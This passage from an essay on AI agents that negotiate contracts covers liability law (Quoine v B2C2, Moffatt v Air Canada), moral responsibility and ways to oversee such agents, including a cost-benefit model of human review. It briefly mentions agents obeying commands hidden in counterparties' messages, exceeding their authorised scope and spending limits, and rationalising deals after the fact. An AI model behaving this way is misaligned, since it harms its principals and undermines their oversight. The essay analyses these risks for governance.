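There is little sign that states have enacted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*. The secretariat's report on 2025 (UNCITRAL, 2026) lists enactments of three other model laws that year but none of this one. A later overview, dated 1 September 2026 (UNCITRAL, 2026), tracks eleven model laws and has no column for this one, though that omission does not prove that no state has enacted it.

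The Commonwealth launched its own model law on digital trade on 30 September 2025 (Commonwealth Secretariat, *Commonwealth launches model law to unlock growth in digital trade*, 2025). Maharaj's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* explains that the law recognises the use of automated systems to form and perform contracts. According to *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, an article in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, it also aims to help Commonwealth states adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including the one on automated contracting.

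Firms can also write rules for this into their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides terms drafted for a European Law Institute project. The May 2026 version was a working draft that the institute had not approved. In 2025 the institute adopted model rules for digital assistants that make consumer contracts.

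### Whose knowledge counts in a mistake

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide what a party knew when its program had made the deal. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it through its own program. B2C2 was a trading firm, and one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written most of its program.

In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine cut its program off from outside price data, and its exchange soon had very few orders. Quoine's software then automatically closed the positions of some customers who had traded with borrowed money, which meant buying ether, a cryptocurrency, at whatever price was available. Boonen had programmed B2C2's software to use a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when there were too few orders to calculate a normal price. B2C2 therefore sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market price.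 Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew or should have known it. But nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades as they happened, so the majority examined what Boonen had known from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. It accepted that he had set the fallback price to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, without planning to exploit someone else's mistake. It also found that any mistake concerned how the exchange would operate, not the terms of the trades. Quoine was therefore liable for breaking its contract with B2C2.

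One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong, so Mance would have allowed Quoine to cancel them.

The majority's approach works reasonably well for a deterministic program, because Boonen had chosen the number 10 and the court could ask him why. In the machine sale, however, nobody chose the service contract. The engineers who trained the language model had never heard of the buyer, and the employee who wrote "pay at most 100" was not thinking about service.

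Suppose a seller's agent offers five years of service for 4 instead of the intended 40, and the buyer's agent accepts. Anyone who read the messages would suspect an error. But if only the prior knowledge of a programmer or user counts, nobody on the buyer's side knew about the price, so the seller cannot show that they knew it was a mistake. Under that rule, a firm could improve its legal position by not reading its agent's negotiations.

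Mance's approach avoids this problem because a court can apply it even to terms and circumstances that nobody foresaw. The second condition in Article 8 is similar, since it includes what the other party should have known. UNCITRAL also considered a more general rule for finding a party's state of mind, based on how the system was designed and the circumstances in which it was deployed, but decided to leave the matter to judges.

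Unlike B2C2's program, language-model agents can also leave written evidence of a suspected mistake. The buyer's agent might write in its working notes that the seller has probably left out a zero. Under the majority's approach in *Quoine*, that note would not count as a person's knowledge. But a firm that kept the notes would find it hard to argue that it could not have known.

### When a chatbot misstates the terms

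*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) concerned a much smaller sum. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt flew, then applied for the reduction and was refused.

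Air Canada argued before a British Columbia tribunal that it was not responsible for information from its chatbot. The tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay about C$651 in damages, plus interest and fees.

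The Moffatt ruling supports the view that a company cannot escape responsibility by blaming its software. But it offers limited guidance on unlisted terms, because Moffatt won on the ground that the airline had negligently given him false information. The tribunal did not decide that the chatbot had made a new contract. The case was also a small claim, so the decision does not bind other courts.

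Moffatt's honest reliance also mattered. A customer who gets free stock from Claudius by showing it forged minutes could not claim a reasonable belief that the offer was genuine. If a seller's agent promised a buyer two years of service during ordinary bargaining, the buyer would have a much better case.

### The service contract under these rules

In the machine sale, the result depends on what the buyer told its agent and how much of that the seller knew. Suppose first that the buyer's only instruction was to pay at most 100 for the machine, and its agent accepted the package at 120.

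A human clerk in the agent's place could argue that the limit of 100 covered only the machine, but a court might well find that he had no actual authority to spend 120. The buyer could still have to honour the deal because of apparent authority, especially if firms usually order service with such machines.

The same result is likely with software. Under section 14, the contract can be valid even if nobody at the buyer's firm read it, and under Article 7 the agent's acceptance would count as the buyer's. Article 8 would probably not help the buyer, who can reasonably expect a seller of machines to offer service.

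If the buyer had written "no extras" in the instructions, a clerk who ignored this would be liable to the buyer for the loss, but a seller who knew nothing about the ban could still rely on apparent authority. If the agent is software, the seller is in much the same position, but the buyer has no clerk to claim from. The ban makes it easier for the buyer to argue that it could not have expected the service contract, but Article 8 also requires that the seller knew or should have known this.

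A language-model agent may reveal its instructions, as some did in the MIT competition. If the buyer's agent writes that it is not allowed to buy extras, and the seller's agent then persuades it to accept service anyway, the seller has a record of the ban. A court could find that the seller should have known about the ban even if none of its employees read the message.

The buyer could win under Article 8 and still end up worse off. UNCITRAL explains that the article can defeat a claim that a contract exists, or only a claim that it includes a particular term. If a court removed the service term and kept the price, the buyer would pay 120 for a machine worth 100 to it and lose 20. With the service, which is worth 15 to it, the buyer would lose only 5. The agents agreed on the price and service as a package, so the buyer needs the court to set aside the whole deal.

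### Whether anyone deserves blame

The law can make the buyer pay without finding that anyone did wrong, but that doesn't settle whether anyone is morally responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people can be responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. The manufacturer and operator of a machine that learns may both be unable to predict its behaviour. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what they do.

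His argument seems to fit the service contract, because nobody on the buyer's side foresaw it and the agent may not be the kind of thing that can deserve blame.

The usual reply is that whoever delegates a task remains answerable for it. Sven Nyholm developed a version of this view in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), arguing that self-driving cars and military robots act in collaboration with the people who supervise and manage them, and that responsibility should generally be sought among those people. On this view, the buyer is answerable for the service contract even if it didn't foresee it, because it chose to let an agent sign deals, knew the agent could write its own terms, and expected to benefit.

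This reply is convincing if being answerable means having to explain the decision and put things right. We expect the same of a dog's owner, who cannot predict which visitor the dog will bite. The reply is less convincing as a claim about blame. A buyer who chose a reliable agent, gave it clear instructions and had bad luck can owe the seller 120 without having done anything wrong. Separating these two meanings resolves much of the disagreement.

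But delegation is a weaker basis for responsibility when the principal had little real choice. A firm can test several agents before giving one the power to sign contracts. A consumer whose phone comes with a shopping agent may not know that the agent can agree to new terms. In that case, the company that switched the feature on made more of the decision to delegate.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish warned that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame, even with little control over what happened. She argued that this protects the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

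In procurement, the nearest human might be a clerk who has to approve 300 contracts a day and misses a service clause in one. The clerk's name is on the contract, but the manager who bought the software and set the clerk's workload chose to delegate. The claim that delegators are answerable therefore does not support blaming the clerk, although a firm could easily use it to do so by treating approval as proof of control.

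### Developer, deployer and principal

Up to three parties on the buyer's side may have contributed to a bad deal. The developer trains the model, the deployer turns it into a negotiating service, and the principal uses the service to buy the machine. One company can fill more than one of these roles.

In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) list assigning blame among the challenges when AI agents fail. They also write that an agent may not act on its principal's full preferences, either because the principal cannot express them completely or because the agent misinterprets what the principal did express. They expect misinterpretation to decrease as models improve, but the difficulty of expressing preferences completely may persist.

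This distinction is a reasonable starting point for dividing a loss. If the buyer forgot to mention that it already had a service contract, the developer could not have supplied that fact, and the buyer should usually bear the loss. If the buyer wrote "no extras" and the agent bought service anyway, the buyer had given the necessary instruction, and the fault lies with the model or with how the deployer used it. If Shahidi and colleagues' prediction is right, more of the remaining losses would come from gaps in what principals say.

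A deployer that promised a fixed spending limit but wrote it only into the prompt would bear much of the responsibility when the agent exceeded it. A developer may be partly responsible if its model follows commands hidden in a seller's messages. If the seller lied about what its technicians could repair, the buyer may have a claim against the seller for misrepresentation, even if the agent should have noticed the lie.

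Developers also influence how an agent behaves towards the other side. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the opposing party. If a developer trains an agent to give up some of its principal's gain for the other side's benefit, a principal who was never told can fairly complain about the result.

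Someone with a fair complaint may not have a legal claim. The UN text leaves claims against outside providers to other law, and a provider's contract often limits what a customer can recover. In the United States, a job applicant argued in *Mobley v Workday* that Workday, whose software screened applications for employers, was the employers' agent under discrimination law. A federal court in California allowed that argument to proceed in 2024, and in 2025 it let the age-discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of a larger group. The case concerns hiring, not contracts, and these rulings did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. But they show how a company might become a defendant over its software, which cannot itself be sued.

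Product liability is unlikely to cover a bad bargain, because it mainly compensates people for injuries and property damage. In the United States, the economic-loss rule generally prevents a buyer from using it to recover purely financial losses. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damage to certain property and the loss of certain data, but not the 5 that a firm loses by overpaying for service.

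The result could be different if the new term led to physical harm. An agent might accept a lower price in return for leaving a safety guard off a machine, and the machine might then injure a worker. The worker would still have to show that a product defect caused the injury, and the missing guard may be easier to prove than a defect in the negotiating software.

For a purely financial loss, the buyer's best protection is usually its contract with the provider. The provider could promise to pay if the agent spends more than 100, because both sides can check whether it did. A promise that the agent won't overvalue a new term would be much harder to enforce, because they would first have to agree on what the term was worth to the buyer.

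## How to oversee an agent that may propose new terms

Buyers who cannot easily recover a loss have good reason to decide in advance what their agent may do with an unlisted term. They can forbid such terms, require approval for each one, allow those below a set value, or leave the decision to the agent and review the deals later.

### Four arrangements

With a closed list, the agent can agree only to issues in its model. A simple program can check every contract against the list, so a seller's persuasive story about its technicians can't get an unlisted term accepted. But the buyer loses every deal that needs a new term, including the machine with service at 120, which would have left the buyer 5 better off if service was worth 25. To reduce this loss, the buyer can have its agents report the terms they had to decline, then price the common ones and add them to the list for next time.

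If the principal must approve every unlisted term, the agent can discuss and draft anything but cannot make a new term binding. The buyer can still get the service contract, and someone who knows whether the buyer already has one can review the term first. The review takes that person's time, and the seller may find another customer while the agent waits.

A ceiling lets the agent accept small new terms by itself and requires the principal's approval for larger ones. It works better if it applies to the most the principal could lose than to the agent's own estimate of a term's cost, because an agent that underestimates a risk will also avoid the review. The onion contract in Anthropic's shop cost nothing to sign, but if onions had risen to $1.65 a pound, the shop would have owed $400. Some promises, such as accepting liability for injuries, have no obvious maximum, so the agent should refer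 them to the principal however cheap they look. The principal also needs a limit on the total, or a seller could avoid a ceiling of 100 by selling the agent ten extras at 90 each.

Full discretion is the fastest arrangement, and it lets an agent close a deal while its principal is asleep. A later review usually cannot undo a binding contract, but it can stop the agent from repeating a mistake. Suppose an agent would make the same mistake ten times in a year, and each one costs 400. If a review catches the mistake after the second time, the principal loses 800 instead of 4,000. If the ten mistakes are unrelated, the review may save nothing.

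Every arrangement except full discretion requires the agent to stay within a limit. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A written instruction is therefore a weak limit on its own. A purchasing system that rejects any order above 100 is stronger because it applies the limit whatever the agent decides.

### Agreement subject to approval at home

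Human delegates also refer terms back. A diplomat can sign a treaty *ad referendum*, which means the signature becomes definitive only once the responsible body at home confirms it, according to the United Nations definition quoted in FOPL's *Useful to know in the context of TPP and copyright treaties*. Before then, the signature can still establish the text as authentic, settling its wording, if the states have not agreed on another procedure, under Article 10 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1987).

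A delegate or program may have to refer a term back for approval even if its judgement is good. An ambassador, for example, may understand a treaty better than anyone at the ministry and still have no right to commit the country.

A buyer's agent could use the same practice by writing, "Machine with two years' service at 120, subject to the buyer's confirmation by noon tomorrow." The buyer then has one definite package, which it should confirm or refuse as a whole. The condition also gives some legal protection, because a seller who has read it can hardly claim it believed the agent could bind the buyer.

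If the seller promises to hold the offer open until noon, it can't sell the machine to anyone else before then, while the buyer can keep looking for a better deal. The seller may therefore ask for a higher price in return or refuse to wait. The buyer could also abuse the arrangement by sending its agent back each time to ask for 118. Sellers who expect this will ask for more in the first round.

### What review costs and saves

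Requiring approval for new terms is worthwhile when it prevents losses greater than the cost of review. In an invented example, a firm's agents conduct 1,000 negotiations, and 50 of them produce an unlisted term. A reviewer who costs 60 an hour spends 20 minutes on each term, so reviewing all 50 costs 1,000. If 10 of the terms would lose the firm 400 each, a perfect reviewer saves it 4,000, or 3,000 after the cost of review.

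Whether review is worthwhile depends mostly on the share of unlisted terms that are bad. Each review costs 20 and a bad term loses the firm 400, so review saves money only if more than 5 per cent of unlisted terms are bad. With 2 bad terms among the 50, the firm would spend 1,000 to save 800.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer approves 3 of the 10 bad terms, the saving falls to 2,800. The reviewer may also reject good terms. Suppose each of the other 40 deals would leave the firm 150 better off than no deal, and a deal falls through if the reviewer rejects its new term. Rejecting 4 good terms then costs the firm 600.

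That leaves 39 approved deals, 36 good and 3 bad. If a third of the counterparties have given up waiting, the firm loses 12 more good deals, worth 1,800, and avoids one bad deal by chance.

| Case | Losses avoided | Gains lost | Cost of review | Net benefit of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bad terms, perfect reviewer, no delay | 4,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 bad terms, perfect reviewer, no delay | 800 | 0 | 1,000 | −200 |
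| 10 bad terms, reviewer approves 3 of them | 2,800 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| The same, and reviewer rejects 4 good terms | 2,800 | 600 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| The same, and a third of approved deals lost to delay | 3,200 | 2,400 | 1,000 | −200 |

In the last case, full discretion earns the firm 40 × 150 − 10 × 400 = 2,000 from these 50 negotiations. Review, with all its errors and delays, earns 1,800, and a closed list earns nothing. If more than about 27 per cent of the new terms were bad, full discretion would do worse than a closed list. With 20 bad terms out of 50, for example, it would lose the firm 3,500.

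The same reasoning gives a rough figure for a ceiling. Let $c$ be the cost of a review, $p$ the chance that a term is bad and $q$ the chance that the reviewer catches a bad one. Ignoring delays and wrongly rejected terms, a review is worth its cost if the possible loss is greater than:

$$\frac{c}{p\,q}$$

If a review costs 20 and one new term in five is bad, a perfect reviewer is worth using only when a bad term would cause a loss of more than 20 / 0.2 = 100. If the reviewer catches only 70 per cent of bad terms, that threshold rises to about 143. A careless supervisor is therefore a reason to give the agent more freedom, because a careless review prevents less loss and costs just as much.

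In the machine sale, a buyer who pays 120 can lose at most 20, if the service turns out to be worthless. A review that costs 20 could never save more than it costs. If the prices were in thousands, the buyer could lose 20,000, and a review costing 20 would be cheap by comparison.

A firm will not know the share of bad terms when it starts. It could review every unlisted term at first and set a ceiling once it has some results. It should still check a random sample below the ceiling, because sellers who discover the ceiling will design offers to fit under it.

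### How much people can read and notice

Reviewing 50 terms takes almost 17 hours, and someone first has to find them among 1,000 negotiations. Spending 20 minutes on each negotiation's record would take about 333 hours and cost 20,000, five times the most that review could save.

Agents can quickly produce more than people can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026), a study of Anthropic's own workforce, estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. The estimate is based on the average amount of text that agents produced per session (Hochstein, 2026, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*), so it doesn't measure how long employees actually spent reading.

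Agents also spend a lot of time waiting for people. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that they wait around 80 per cent of the time in interactive sessions, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes the figure as the share of session delays that come from waiting for human input. On either reading, an agent that needs approval may wait far longer than the 20 minutes the review takes. Hochstein points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle coding agent may cost very little, but a seller may leave while a negotiating agent waits for approval.

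Supervision is already taking up more of these employees' work with agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that setting up, directing and supervising agents rose from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. TechRadar reports that the number of contracts per legal worker roughly tripled. If their hours stayed the same, legal staff had about a third as much time for each contract.

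These figures come from one company, which sells the agents it studied. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that the study used internal data and 17 employee interviews, and that its authors do not think the rest of the economy could copy many of Anthropic's practices. Outside researchers have questioned the study's motives and framing, according to a *Guardian* report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). The study covers office work in general, so it cannot show how long a purchasing manager would need to review unlisted terms.

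A reviewer with enough time may still miss a bad term. In an Inc. Russia article about the study, a Drexel University professor warns that when an AI system works reliably for months, employees learn that checking it rarely changes the result, but they still have to step in and take responsibility when it fails. The article links this to automation bias, in which people miss problems or follow a program's recommendation despite evidence against it.

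If this applies to negotiation, reviewers could become less careful as agents improve. A reviewer who finds a bad term in every five will probably stay alert, but someone who finds one in every 200 may start approving terms without reading them. The principals may not notice bad terms either, since participants in Anthropic's employee market rated deals by weaker agents as about as fair as those by stronger agents. A firm could measure the problem by inserting test terms that it knows are bad. If the reviewer approves 6 out of 10, the firm should not count on review to catch most of the real ones.

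It can also make unlisted terms easier to find. The contract form could have a field for each listed issue, one free-text field for everything else, and a clause saying that no promise outside the form is binding. Any text in the free-text field would trigger a review. The reviewer should see the actual wording as well as the agent's summary, because an agent that misunderstood a term will probably summarise it wrongly too.

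### Dividing the work between person and program

An approval step involves people at the end, when they can only accept or reject a finished package. The Pocket Negotiator project involved them earlier. Jonker and colleagues wanted the person to supply context while the software searched the possible contracts and advised on what to offer and when to accept or walk away.

They divide a negotiation into private preparation, joint exploration, bidding and closing. During joint exploration, the parties talk without making offers and try to widen the range of possible agreements as much as they can. New issues can therefore come up before the bidding starts, while a person is there to value them. In the machine sale, the buyer's manager would hear about the service contract in this phase and tell the program that it is worth 15, because the firm already has some cover. The program could then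 work out that 120 is too much to pay for the package.

If the parties cannot confirm a deal at the closing stage, they go back to an earlier phase, so an unexpected term need not end the talks. But this arrangement requires a person in every negotiation. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 negotiations would again take 20,000 minutes of human time, so it suits a few large contracts better than many small ones.

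The prototype's way of asking about preferences could also help someone value a new term. It first asks about the user's interests, then suggests preferences that the user can change. It starts with interests because people's values tend to be more stable than their preferences about a particular purchase. When Jonker and colleagues involved users in the design, they found that people wanted to feel in charge of their profile rather than just answer the system's questions. A program could likewise suggest 25 for the service contract, based on the buyer's wish to avoid stoppages, and let the manager lower it to 15, although a tired manager might simply accept the 25.

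Kersten and Mallory were warier of suggestions like this. They argued that a support system may lack much of the relevant information, so it should confront users with their inconsistencies instead of supplying solutions. It should let them compare possible deals, build scenarios and change how they described the problem. They proposed this for systems that advise human negotiators, but an approval screen could work the same way.

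Suppose the manager has told the program that a major fault would cost 250 and has a one in ten chance of happening, but she then refuses to pay 15 for a contract that would prevent every major fault. A program that recommends solutions would tell her to accept, because the contract is worth 25 by her own figures. A program built on Kersten and Mallory's proposal would show her the conflict and ask which of her answers she wants to change.

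She might realise that 250 was too high. Or she might explain that she doesn't want outside technicians to see a confidential product, an issue missing from the program's model. Either answer would also be useful in later negotiations, while a bare refusal would leave the program with the same faulty model.

This method cannot catch figures that are consistent but wrong. If the manager thinks faults are twice as likely as they are, and is willing to pay accordingly, the program will find no conflict. The questions also take up the manager's already scarce attention, and a busy manager may change an answer just to make them stop. The program should ask only when the conflict is large enough to affect the decision.

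### What to record about a new term

To judge an unlisted term later, a reviewer needs to know who proposed it, what reason they gave, what value the agent assumed and which instruction it relied on. In the machine sale, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Service contract at 120 with the machine |
|---|---|
| Who proposed it | The seller's agent, after the buyer's agent refused to go above 100 |
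| Reason given | The seller's technicians are nearby and will prevent every major fault |
| Value assumed | 25 to the buyer (a 0.1 chance of a fault that costs 250) |
| Instruction relied on | "Every breakdown costs us a week of production" |

The first entry helps a firm tell whether its agents are too easily persuaded. If most of the money-losing terms came from sellers, the firm can require approval for sellers' terms and leave its agents free to propose their own. The reason given shows what the agent believed when it agreed, and is evidence against the seller if the technicians turn out to be 300 miles away. The record should include the original messages, since a language-model agent may recall or summarise a reason incorrectly.

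The agent must record the assumed value before it accepts. If asked months later why it paid 120, it can easily produce a figure that makes the deal look sensible. Kersten and Mallory similarly observed that if human negotiators may give any explanation afterwards, an analyst can adjust the list of issues until their compromise counts as efficient. A reviewer can learn more from a figure of 25 recorded beforehand, because it can turn out to be wrong.

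The record should quote the instruction exactly and identify the version in force at the time. If the buyer had also written "no extras", the agent ignored an instruction. If the buyer had only described the cost of breakdowns, the instructions left a gap that the agent had to fill. This affects who should bear the loss and whether the buyer needs a different agent or clearer instructions.

A reviewer should ask whether 25 was a reasonable estimate given what the agent could have known, rather than judge the term only by what happened next. If the chance of a major fault is one in ten each year, the contract will look like a waste of money in about nine years out of ten because no major fault will occur. The firm can also check the agents' estimates against many records together. If agents assumed an average value of 25 for service contracts, and the firm's repair records later support an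 average of only 15, the firm can correct the estimate or add service to the list of issues at a value of 15.
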